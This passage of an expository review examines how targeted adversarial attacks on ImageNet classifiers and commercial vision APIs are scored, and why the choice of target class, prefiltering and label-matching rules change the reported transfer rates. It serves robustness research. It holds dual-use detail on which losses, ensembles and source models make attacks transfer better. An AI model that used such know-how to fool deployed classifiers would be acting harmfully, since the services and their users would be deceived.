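A model's prediction list ranks all 1,000 classes from most to least probable. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, the true class is 1st, the most probable wrong class is 2nd, and the least-likely class is 1,000th. An attacker without access to the victim model can only use the source model's list, which may differ from the victim's.

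The rank of a class depends on the photograph and the model, but the distance in meaning between two classes is fixed. A class that is unrelated in meaning can still rank high because it looks similar. When Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of VGG-16, the first wrong class that all three ResNets output was "orange", a fruit unrelated to anemone fish but often similar to them in color.

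How far apart two classes are in meaning is also partly a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues picked targets by hand that they considered far from the true class, including a sea lion for a pug and an eel for a small bird.

### The least-likely class

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely class as a target to avoid trivial errors on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They saw no need for it in small data sets such as handwritten digits, where the classes are few and clearly distinct.

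Targeting the least likely class is easy to automate because it needs no human judgement or hierarchy of meanings. It also nearly always gives a target that is distant in meaning, as Su's team confirmed on Inception-v1. But it doesn't guarantee that the targets are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. If a few classes are least likely for many images, the measured rate will depend heavily on how easy those classes are to reach.

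Kurakin and colleagues targeted the least-likely class because they wanted a strong attack that caused striking mistakes. They mostly scored it by how many images the model misclassified, and were not trying to measure how often a target transfers. Later researchers adopted the least-likely class to measure targeted transfer, and it turned out to be one of the hardest targets.

### Best, average and worst cases

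Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the choice of target as part of the result. They defined three cases:

- Average case: choose the target at random from the wrong classes.
- Best case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- Worst case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

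Running 999 attacks per image was too slow for ImageNet, so the best and worst cases were approximated with 100 randomly sampled targets. Such a sample includes the hardest class only 10% of the time, but its hardest class is on average about the tenth hardest of the 999, which is close enough for most purposes.

The attack had full access to the model and always reached the target, so the choice of target affected the size of the change to the image rather than the success rate. The table gives the mean size of the change for the main attack, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Image sizes differ between data sets, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

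| Data set | Classes | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner label the first column "untargeted" and the last "least likely". The choice of target mattered much more on ImageNet than on either ten-class data set, probably because its 1,000 classes include both closer and more distant alternatives to the true class.

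On the 0 to 255 scale, the three ImageNet perturbation sizes correspond to an RMSD of about 0.16, 0.47 and 1.1. The largest is a twentieth of the RMSD in the 2016 transfer experiment, and perturbations this small rarely transfer. These sizes measure how far away a target class is on the model under attack, not how often attacks aimed at it transfer.

The one-step fast gradient sign method, a simpler attack on the same network, was even more sensitive to the choice of target. It made the network misclassify every image, but it produced a random target class for only 2% of them and the least-likely class for none.

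Zhao and colleagues adapted the three cases to transfer. Their average case is again a random target. Their worst case is the lowest-ranked class, which the attacker can look up in advance rather than find by trial. In their best case, any wrong class counts as a success, so the targeted rate is essentially the untargeted rate. Su's team had already used least-likely targets in 2018, although Zhao and colleagues write that earlier researchers had tested transfer attacks only in the best and average cases.

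In their 2016 experiments with printed photographs, Kurakin and colleagues use "average case" to refer to a random selection of images, not to target classes.

### What happens as the target moves down the list?

Zhao and colleagues ran three attacks on the 1,000 competition images, with targets at six ranks, ε = 16 and enough rounds for the attacks to converge. The attacks differed only in their loss. The first used cross-entropy. The second, Po+Trip, used a combination of two distance measures that an earlier team had designed for targeted attacks. The third directly raised the target's logit. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim classified as the target class.

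| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

The success rate falls at every step for every loss, but not evenly. With cross-entropy, it falls by 40 of the 65 points between the 2nd and 200th ranks, then changes slowly until the 800th. With the logit attack, it falls little near the top of the list. Both lose 12 points over the last 200 ranks, so the least-likely class is clearly harder to target than a merely unlikely one.

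The order of the attacks reverses at lower ranks. Cross-entropy is the best of the three at the 2nd rank, where it leads the logit attack by 6 points, but it trails by 5 points at the 10th rank and by 28 at the 1,000th. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points at the 2nd rank and 3.6 at the 10th, even if the two samples were independent, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only the 2nd-ranked class would conclude that cross-entropy is the best loss for targeted transfer, which is wrong for nearly every other target.

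Zhao and colleagues do not explain why cross-entropy does best at the top of the list. One possible reason is that it also pushes down the other classes, in proportion to their probability, while the logit loss does not. This helps when the target closely resembles the true class, because a change that makes the target more probable may raise the true class as well. With a distant target, the true class is less likely to rise too, and the main problem with cross-entropy is that its gradient fades as the source model becomes confident.

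The rates at the 500th rank are also close to what a random target should give, because the high and low rates at the two ends of the list roughly cancel out. If the rates change linearly between the six ranks, the average over all wrong classes is 45% for cross-entropy, 55% for Po+Trip and 70% for the logit loss.

### Which models did the experiment use?

The paper does not name the source and victim for this experiment, but they were probably ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, judging by a later study. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested cross-entropy and logit attacks on the same images with the same ε, though with 200 rounds instead of 300. With least-likely targets, its rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were 25.8% for cross-entropy and 51.6% for logit, close to the earlier experiment's 25.1% and 52.8% at the 1,000th rank. The highest rates among the other 15 pairs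 it tested were 15.0% and 38.6%, from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

ResNet-50 was therefore very probably the source and DenseNet-121 the victim. This also strengthens the case that the competition organisers assigned their targets at random, which relied on a match between the official targets and the 500th rank on this pair of models. The least-likely results identify the pair without assuming anything about the official targets.

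ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is an unusually easy pair, so the 25% and 53% are not typical of least-likely targets. Zeng and colleagues show how the effect varies with the source. Each cell is an average over four victims, including a transformer, which is a newer type of network with a very different design.

| Source model | Cross-entropy, random target | Cross-entropy, least likely | Logit, random target | Logit, least likely |
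|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1% | 11.3% | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 3.0% | 24.2% | 12.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Inception v3 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

For the first three sources, random targets give higher success rates, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The choice of target changes the rate by a smaller proportion for stronger attacks. The best of the six attacks in the study mixes features from other images into the source model's computations. With ResNet-50 as the source, its success rate fell only from 60.9% to 47.9%.

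Inception v3 is an exception, because least-likely targets did slightly better than random ones with all six attacks. The differences are all below one percentage point, and the attacks share the same images and targets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Some of Inception v3's least-likely classes may also happen to be easy to reach.

These ratios give a rough idea of how much the hand-picked targets lowered the single-source rate in 2016. If those targets were as hard as least-likely classes, random targets might have raised the 1.55% rate by up to a factor of 3, to between 4 and 5%. That would still be far below the untargeted rate of 80%, so the choice between random and distant targets cannot explain the gap.

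### Why are near targets easier?

Carlini and Wagner's results show that a near target requires a smaller change. Under a fixed limit such as ε = 16, the attack can use the rest of the limit to push the image further into the target class, where other models are more likely to classify it as the target. A distant target leaves less of the limit for this extra push.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. When two models both misclassified an untargeted image that Liu and colleagues had made on VGG-16, the two models gave the same wrong class in 12.8 to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Random choices among the wrong classes would match in 0.1% of cases. Agreement was highest among the three ResNets, at 29 to 40%.

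The pairs that include VGG-16 can be compared directly with the targeted results. The image counts below, each out of 100, follow from the percentages and error counts that Liu and colleagues report.

| Victim | Untargeted images misclassified | Same wrong class as VGG-16 | Targeted images classified as the hand-picked target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
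| ResNet-50 | 83 | 19 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 339 | 65 | 6 |

In 65 of the 400 tests (16%), the victim output the same wrong class that the attack had produced on VGG-16. The attacker can see that class before sending the image to the victim, so could have named it as the target in advance. The hand-picked targets succeeded in 1.5% of tests with the same source, photographs and victims, and nearly the same RMSD. The near-zero rate from 2016 therefore applies to an attacker who wants a particular distant class. An attacker who accepted whatever wrong class the source model produced would have succeeded about eleven times as often.

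The wrong classes that victim models output are mostly ones they already ranked high for the clean image. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 adversarial images that had transferred between seven classifiers in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They started from 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly and used two attacks, projected gradient descent with ε = 38 and the C&W attack. For each adversarial image, they checked where the wrong class had ranked in the victim's predictions for the clean image.

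| Place in the victim's list for the clean image | Share of the errors | Average share per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 3rd | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| 4th and 5th | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 6th to 1,000th | 28.9% | 0.03% |

Four of the 999 wrong classes accounted for 71% of the errors. The victim model was about a thousand times as likely to predict a class ranked 2nd or 3rd as an average class ranked below 5th.

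The chance level for a targeted attack depends on the target's rank. Suppose an attack makes the victim err on 80% of images and does nothing to favour its target. If the errors are distributed as in the table, the victim will output a target in 2nd or 3rd place for about 24% of the images, and a target below 5th place for about 0.02%. The usual chance level of 0.1% is the average over all wrong classes and holds only for random targets. A targeted rate of 20% would be strong evidence of targeted transfer if the targets were random, but no evidence of it if they were ranked 2nd.

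The exact shares depend on how Ozbulak and colleagues ran the attacks. They checked each image after every round and stopped once it had become adversarial. An image that has just crossed a boundary is more likely to be in a neighbouring class than one pushed further, so longer attacks might spread the errors across more classes. The attacker would also have to use the source model's list, which only partly matches the victim's.

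### How many of the errors are serious?

Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet to measure closeness in meaning, by counting how often the wrong class belonged to the same group as the true one. The random-error column below is (number of classes in the group − 1) / 999.

| Group of the true class | Classes in the group | Errors within the group | Expected if errors were random | Errors within the victim's top five |
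|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Cats and their relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 80.1% |

More errors stay within the same group when the group is large, partly because large groups contain more classes, but even in small groups far more errors do so than would if they were random.

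The last column shows again that the classes the victim ranks highest are not always the closest in meaning. For crustaceans, 80.1% of the errors fell in the victim's top five but only 46.9% were other crustaceans, so at least 33% of the errors went to high-ranked classes that were not crustaceans. For dogs, at least 9% of the errors went to other members of the dog family that had not ranked in the top five.

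Ozbulak and colleagues question whether an attack has succeeded if it only changes the prediction from one breed of brown dog to another. They argue that researchers should take the class hierarchy into account when they report untargeted attacks. Doing so could change the rate a lot. If an untargeted attack succeeded on 80% of dog photographs, and 84.6% of the errors were other members of the dog family, only 12% of the photographs would be classified as something outside that family. Over all classes, leaving out errors in the top five would reduce a rate of 80% to 23%.

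So part of the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer arises because reaching the nearest wrong class, an easier error, counts as a success for an untargeted attack, while a random or distant target is almost never a near class. But 23% is still about 15 times the single-source targeted rate of 1.55%, so most of the difficulty comes from having to reach one particular distant class.

### One attack, three headline rates

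Suppose that three teams test the same attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on the 1,000 competition images. One uses the 2nd-ranked class as the target, another uses the official targets, and the last uses the least-likely class. If Zhao's rank experiment did use this pair of models, they would report:

| Target policy | Cross-entropy | Logit | Lead of the logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd-ranked class | 89.9% | 83.8% | −6.1 points |
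| Official target | 42.6% | 72.5% | +29.9 points |
| Least-likely class | 25.1% | 52.8% | +27.7 points |

All three teams could accurately call their result the targeted transfer rate at ε = 16, but the highest rate is 3.6 times the lowest with cross-entropy and 1.6 times the lowest with the logit loss.

Comparisons between papers can mislead in either direction when they choose targets differently. The logit loss is far better than cross-entropy when both use the official targets, but its 72.5% on those targets looks worse than the 89.9% another paper might report for cross-entropy with 2nd-ranked targets. Pooling several policies can also mislead. An equal mixture of official and least-likely targets would give the logit attack a rate of 62.7%, which is not its rate under either policy.

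Papers increasingly report results for each target-selection policy separately. Zeng and colleagues give full tables for random and least-likely targets, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports random-target and "most difficult-target" scenarios.

### Does distance in meaning matter by itself?

The rank experiment does not show whether meaning has a separate effect, because classes that rank low are usually also distant in meaning. A recent study measures similarity more directly, partly with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

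*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses similarity between class names to find the easiest and hardest targets. It compares WordNet with language models and CLIP as sources of that similarity, across three classifiers and five attacks. One of its measures checks the chosen targets against the classes that the classifier itself represents as similar. CLIP was consistently better than WordNet at finding distant, hard-to-reach targets, and about as good at finding near ones. Its advantage may come from having also learned what classes look like, whereas WordNet groups them by what they are. The comparison covers only how hard a target is to reach, and a target that is hard to reach on one model may not be equally hard to transfer.

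CLIP would be a less suitable measure for some newer transfer attacks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their attacker chooses a target image instead of a class, and alters the original image until several source models represent the two images similarly. Attacks of this type typically use models such as CLIP as their source, so a high CLIP similarity between the original and the target would mean that the image starts out close to its target on the source model. The similarity would therefore be more like a high rank than an independent measure of meaning.

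A cleaner test would keep the target's rank fixed and vary how far its meaning is from that of the true class. For each photograph, a researcher could take several classes that the source model ranks around 200th, sort them by WordNet distance from the true class, and compare the transfer rates. If the rates were equal, rank would be enough to describe how hard a target is.

### Some classes are hard to reach from anywhere

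Target classes also differ in difficulty in ways that rank and distance in meaning don't capture. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the only source model and reported the success rate for individual target classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the rates on a ResNet were 95.3% for bicycle, 87.0% for tiger, 82.4% for motorcycle, 65.3% for cup and 14.6% for road.

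The other four victims, which had different architectures, showed much the same pattern. Road was the hardest of the five targets on every model, with rates between 14.6% and 26.5%, and cup was always the second hardest. This suggests that the difficulty depends largely on the class rather than the victim. The paper attributes this to models recognising some classes by features such as colour or broad, smooth patterns, which a small change to the image cannot easily imitate. On ImageNet, Labrador was one of the difficult targets.

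Differences between target classes matter most for tests that use only a few targets, such as the ten-target design. The rates for the five classes on the ResNet have a standard deviation of about 32 points. If ImageNet classes varied as much, the standard error of a ten-target average would be about 10 points, compared with about 5 points for a standard deviation of 15.

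## What counts as a success?

Researchers can run the same attack on the same images, with the same target classes, and still report very different rates because they count successes differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues aimed an iterative attack at the least-likely class and reported transfer rates of 9 to 15% between different Inception networks in their main transfer table. They counted any error by the victim model as a transfer, so these are untargeted rates for a targeted attack. Although they are six to ten times as high as the targeted rate of 1.55% from Liu's experiment, the two are not directly comparable.

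Kurakin and colleagues were studying how to defend a model, so any error mattered. They do not report how often the victim output the least-likely class, which was the target. Since outputting the target is also an error, their table implies that the targeted rate on the images they counted was at most 15% for any pair of models, and it may have been close to zero.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also counts any error as a success when it scores a one-step attack aimed at the least-likely class. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of 10,000 random test images that had been perturbed using Inception v4. Very few of those errors can have been on target, since one-step attacks rarely reach a distant target even on the source model.

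### Prefiltering

The 9 to 15% is also a prefiltered rate. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images from 1,000 random photographs and kept only those where the source model classified the original correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. They give the unfiltered error rates in an appendix. The table shows both rates for images made on one copy of Inception v3 and tested on another, which was trained from different random starting values and with the training images in a different order. All the attacks used ε = 16.

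| Attack | Errors on the source, all images | Errors on the victim, prefiltered images | Errors on the victim, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

For the least-likely attack, most of the difference between 13% and 32% comes from photographs that the networks misclassify even without an attack. An ordinary Inception v3 gets 21.6% of clean validation images wrong, so the source would have classified about 784 of the 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack. The attack fooled it on nearly all of these, so 13% is about 102 errors on the victim.

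The victim made about 320 errors over all 1,000 images. The remaining 218 must have come from the roughly 216 photographs that the source misclassified before the attack. The counts do not match exactly because the percentages are rounded and the two tables may use different samples. They still suggest that the victim misclassified nearly all of these photographs, and that they account for about two thirds of the errors behind the 32%. The victim would have misclassified many of those photographs without any attack.

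Prefiltering has the opposite effect on the fast gradient sign method, which often fails on its own source model. The 65% error rate on the source includes the clean errors, so only about 430 of the 1,000 images pass the filter. Discarding the failures raises the error rate on the victim from 52% to 56%. Prefiltering therefore widens the gap between the attacks. The fast gradient sign method causes errors 1.6 times as often as the least-likely attack without prefiltering, and more than four times as often with it.

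This filter checks only the source model. If the victim misclassifies a clean photograph that the source gets right, the photograph stays in the sample and will probably count as a successful transfer. If the victim got 5% of the remaining photographs wrong when they were clean, the attack would account for only about 8 of the 13 percentage points.

Whether to prefilter depends on the attacker. An attacker who needs any one image to get past a classifier can try many photographs on the source model and send only those that work there. The rate over all images better describes an attack in which one particular photograph has to be altered, because the attacker cannot choose another.

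A prefiltered rate can also change because the number of images passing the filter changes. Kurakin and colleagues checked for this when they found that transfer rises with ε. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the victim grew by more than 20%, so the filter did not cause the rise.

### Four rates from one set of images

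Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, report rates with and without prefiltering for both kinds of success. They start only from photographs that the source and the victim both classify correctly, so neither model's errors on unperturbed images are counted as successes.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 such photographs shows how the four rates differ. After a targeted attack, the images fall into three groups by the source model's output.

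| Output of the source model | Images | Victim is wrong | Victim outputs the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 500 | 250 | 25 |
| Another wrong class | 300 | 110 | 4 |
| True class | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| All images | 1,000 | 400 | 30 |

The four measures are:

| Name used by Inkawhich and colleagues | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | victim wrong ÷ all images = 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
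| Untargeted transfer rate | both models wrong ÷ source wrong = 360 / 800 | 45% |
| Targeted success rate | victim outputs target ÷ all images = 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Targeted transfer rate | both output target ÷ source outputs target = 25 / 500 | 5% |

Many papers use "transfer rate" for a share of all the images, but Inkawhich and colleagues use it only for prefiltered rates. The matching rate in Liu's experiment and the score in the 2017 competition both correspond to the targeted success rate of Inkawhich and colleagues.

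Write w for the share of images that reach the target on the source model, T for the prefiltered targeted rate, and r for the rate at which the remaining images hit the target on the victim. Then:

targeted success rate = w · T + (1 − w) · r

In the example, this is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%. If every image reaches its target on the source, w is 1 and the two targeted rates are equal. This was true of the single-source attack in 2016, so prefiltering would not change the 1.55% rate. Prefiltering would make a large difference to the same study's one-step targeted attack, which reached the target on the source for about one image in 100. Its prefiltered rate would depend on a single image and could only be 0% or 100%.

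T measures how often a second model assigns an image to the target class when the source model does. The targeted success rate also counts images that fail on the source model, so it measures how well the whole procedure works for someone who cannot discard those images.

The experiments in the 2020 paper show how much error and targeted success can differ for the same images. Inkawhich and colleagues gave each photograph a random target from all 1,000 classes, set ε to 16 and ran ten rounds. The table shows the results for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The last column is the targeted success rate divided by the error.

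| Attack | Error | Targeted success rate | Share of errors on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 21.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Momentum | 45.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Feature attack | 64.3% | 18.1% | 28% |
| Feature attack, also pushing away from the true class | 91.9% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Feature attack, also maximising the change in features | 81.7% | 30.9% | 38% |

The feature attacks train small extra classifiers on the source model's internal features, then change the image until its features look typical of the target class. The version that also pushes away from the true class causes the most errors, but the version that maximises the change in features hits the target more often. This holds for all four pairs of models in the paper, so ranking these attacks by error would each time favour the one that hits the target less often.

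The momentum row also helps show how often targeted images fool a victim without producing the target, which the 2016 tables don't show. Across the four pairs, the momentum attack made the victim misclassify 44 to 49% of the images but produced the target label on only 1.3 to 2.9%. Under the scoring rule in Kurakin's table, this attack would appear to transfer nearly half the time.

### First prediction or first five?

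Under top-5 scoring, a targeted attack succeeds if the target class is among the five predictions, while an untargeted attack succeeds only if the true class is missing from all five. Switching from top-1 to top-5 therefore raises the targeted success rate and lowers the untargeted one, which narrows the gap between them.

Liu and colleagues based their conclusions on top-1 results but included top-5 results in an appendix. The untargeted rates below are 100% minus the accuracy they report, and the means cover all pairs or victims.

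| Attack | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One source, targeted: highest pair | 4% | 11% |
| One source, targeted: mean | 1.55% | 4.35% |
| One source, untargeted: mean | 80% | 58% |
| Four sources, targeted: range over victims | 11–46% | 32–88% |
| Four sources, targeted: mean | 32% | 69% |
| Four sources, untargeted: range over victims | 94–100% | 80–89% |
| Four sources, untargeted: mean | 97% | 86% |

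With one source model, the untargeted rate is about 51 times the targeted rate under top-1 scoring and 13 times under top-5. The targeted rate is still low, and larger changes to the image did not raise it. At an RMSD of about 31, the mean top-5 rate was 4.2%. Some of the increase over the top-1 rate occurs because the target label is more likely to appear by chance when five predictions count.

Pairs of models with similar designs gained the most. The mean rose from 2.5% to 8.5% for the six pairs of ResNets and from 1.1% to 2.6% for the other 14 pairs. In many of these tests, the attack evidently moved the target class far up the victim's list but not to the top.

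For the ensemble attack, the scoring rule affects whether targeted transfer looks harder than untargeted transfer. When the victim was a ResNet, the top-1 rates were 38 to 46% for targeted images and 98 to 100% for untargeted ones. The top-5 rates were nearly equal, at 86 to 88% for targeted images and 87 to 89% for untargeted ones. The comparison also favours the targeted attack, because its images had an RMSD of about 30, against 17 for the untargeted ones.

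Top-5 scoring also allows the targeted rate to exceed the untargeted rate on the same images, which is impossible under top-1 scoring. Suppose the true class is French bulldog, the target is volcano, and the victim ranks French bulldog first and volcano fifth. The image counts as a targeted success even though the victim's first prediction is correct, but it doesn't count as an untargeted success because the true class is still in the top five.

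Top-5 scoring suits attacks on a search engine or photo library that stores several labels for each picture, since an attacker may only need to add one label to the list. If the system acts on its first prediction, only the top-1 rate measures how often it would do what the attacker wants. Su's and Wu's teams both reported targeted transfer mainly under the top-5 rule, so their main results should be compared with Liu's top-5 rates of 4.35% and 69% rather than the more familiar top-1 rates of 1.55% and 32%.

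### Commercial services with their own labels

Commercial image services usually return a list of labels from their own vocabulary. An ImageNet class may have no exact counterpart there, so a researcher has to decide which labels are close enough and how far down the list they may appear.

Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai with targeted images from their main experiments, 100 made on VGG-16 and 100 on the ensemble that left out ResNet-152. They had no information about Clarifai's models or training data. They first sent Clarifai the 100 original photographs and judged its labels correct.

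Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. With 100 images each, the exact 95% intervals are 0.2 to 7% and 11 to 27%, so the ensemble's advantage is unlikely to be due to sampling. The VGG-16 images had a similarly low success rate, 1 to 2%, on the other ImageNet models. ResNet-152 assigned the target class to 38% of the same ensemble images.

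Liu and colleagues describe these results as subjective, and their examples show why. For a pug with the target "sea lion", Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean". For a viaduct with the target "window screen", the labels included "window" and "wall". A broccoli image with the target "hamster" received "bird" and "animal", which are closer to a hamster than to broccoli but would not count as matches under a strict standard.

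An image of a French bulldog, altered to be classified as "kite", received the labels "feather" and "wing". ImageNet's kite is a bird of prey, so these labels fit the target well, but a judge who thought of the toy would probably reject them. Liu and colleagues do not say which of these answers they counted. Each image accounts for one percentage point, so judging a few images differently would change the 18% by several points.

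Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision with 100 images made on an ensemble of four models. The service returned up to ten labels per image, each with a confidence of at least 50%. These confidences are not probabilities and do not add up to 100%, so several labels can score high at once. The researchers counted a targeted success if the target class appeared anywhere in the list and an untargeted success if the true class did not appear. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same.

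| Loss used in the attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

Like top-5 scoring, this rule favours targeted over untargeted success, because the target can appear in any of up to ten places while the true class must be absent from all of them. Untargeted success was still far more common. The cross-entropy and logit attacks had the same untargeted rate, so that rate alone would not have shown that they differed in how often they reached the target.

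The best result on Google Cloud Vision is also 18%, but it does not replicate the Clarifai result, because the two experiments used different services, attacks, image sets, perturbation sizes and rules for deciding which labels matched.

### Does the large cloud study contradict the 2016 result?

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud). They started with 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and trained their own source models to distinguish only those ten. They combined nine attacks with different versions of the source models in 180 settings, producing 36,000 adversarial images. Attacks with a fixed perturbation limit used about ε = 26.

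To compare labels, they built a dictionary for each service by choosing, by hand, the relevant labels from those it returned for the original photographs of each class. They ignored labels below a minimum confidence of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. An adversarial image was "misclassified" if no remaining label matched its true class, and "matched" if at least one matched its target class.

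The table gives the average rates for images made on ResNet source models. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers shifted every pixel value by about 26, up or down at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the source model.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
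| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The matching rates are all significantly above zero, and Mao and colleagues conclude that their results differ from Liu's finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But a low positive rate is consistent with "almost never", and the 2016 rate of 1.55% was also well above chance. Allowing any label in a list to match is closer to top-5 scoring, under which Liu's single-source mean was 4.35%. That mean is higher than the matching rates on Baidu and AWS and less than half the rates on Google and Aliyun.

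The two studies also define a target differently. Liu and colleagues chose each target class before the attack. Mao and colleagues used whatever class the source model gave to the finished image, even when the attack was untargeted. Under the second definition, a match shows that the service and the source model made a similar mistake. In Liu's data, this happened about eleven times as often as a hit on a class chosen in advance.

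The results for individual attacks support this explanation. C&W, an older method called L-BFGS and the iterative least-likely attack had the lowest matching rates of the nine attacks, and all three aim at a particular class. The researchers' regression implies an average matching rate of about 4% for each of them and about 9% for the fast gradient sign method, which usually has no target. They acknowledge that the two attacks they classify as targeted, C&W and L-BFGS, had lower matching rates than untargeted ones. This is partly because these two attacks search for the smallest change that works, and small changes rarely transfer.

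The dictionary makes matching easier still. In slides about the study, Mao and colleagues show, for example, that the accepted labels for the class "engine" include "Car" and "Van", and those for "baseball" include "Team Sport" and "Athlete". If an attack makes the source model classify a photograph as "baseball", and the service returns "Athlete" because there is a person in the picture, the image counts as matched.

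An image can also count as matched while the service still returns a label for the true class. On Aliyun, 9.7% of the images matched but only 6.4% were misclassified, so at least a third of the matched images (3.3% of all images) still had a label for the true class in the list.

Mao and colleagues recognise that broad labels raise the matching rate and lower the misclassification rate. They argue that this bias does little harm because the matching rates are small. That may be enough for comparing attacks, but the claim against Liu and colleagues depends on those small rates reflecting targeted transfer. If loose matching alone can produce a rate of a few per cent, such a rate is not evidence of targeted transfer.

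A fairer test would compare the matching rates with the rate for unaltered photographs instead of with zero. The C&W images are a rough substitute for unaltered photographs because they differ very little from the originals. They matched about 4% of the time, so unaltered photographs might match at a similar rate. In that case, more than half of the 6.6% average matching rate could be matches that would occur without any attack.

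The noise test suggests a similar problem with misclassification. On all four services, random changes caused more errors than the average attack, so many of the errors may come from general damage to the picture. However, the noise changed every pixel value by the full limit, while most of the attacks made smaller changes.

The study shows that commercial services sometimes make the same mistakes as a small source model trained on ten classes. It also applies one fixed dictionary to every attack, which makes its counts easier to reproduce than the case-by-case judgements in the Clarifai test. But its scoring rules do not support the conclusion that targeted transfer is more common than Liu and colleagues reported.

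### Better scoring when the labels differ

A researcher can avoid most of these judgements by choosing the target from the victim's own labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues did this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?* (2021), using models that had no classes in common. They first sent clean images from each of the source model's classes to the victim and recorded its predictions. In one of their tests, the victims often classified beetles and other insects as "spider", a class the source model did not have. An attacker who wants the victim to output "spider" can therefore aim for "beetle" on the source model.

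The attack counts as a success only if the victim outputs exactly "spider", which avoids having to judge whether two labels are similar enough. The researchers used only photographs that the victim classified correctly before the attack, and they could reliably reach a variety of target classes. However, the method requires some access to the victim beforehand, which an ordinary transfer test does not allow. The victims also had only 15 classes, so a random error would hit the target about 7% of the time (1 in 14), and a 10% success rate would mean much less than on ImageNet.

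For services that return long lists of labels, researchers could estimate the background rate from the answers they already have by scoring each adversarial image again, using another test image's target. If 18% of the images matched their own targets and 3% matched the swapped ones, about 15 points would be due to the attack. If the rates were 18% and 16%, nearly all the apparent successes would come from the scoring rule. The same check would work for the Clarifai and Google tests if the judges did not know which target was real.

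## Was the near-zero rate a fact about the models or about the attacks used?

The near-zero rate was mostly a fact about the attacks. Some attacks published since 2020 make a victim model output the target class for more than half of the images, with a single source model and the usual limit of ε = 16. They run for more rounds, use better losses and, most importantly, randomly alter the image during the attack. But the rate still depends heavily on the source and victim models, and it remains close to zero on adversarially trained victims.

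### The case for more rounds

Zhao and colleagues argued that targeted transfer had looked almost impossible because researchers stopped their attacks too early, usually after 20 rounds or fewer. Researchers had also stopped untargeted attacks this early, but those lose little from it. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that untargeted attacks with momentum stop improving within ten rounds, and that running them longer can reduce transfer. Targeted attacks keep improving for much longer.

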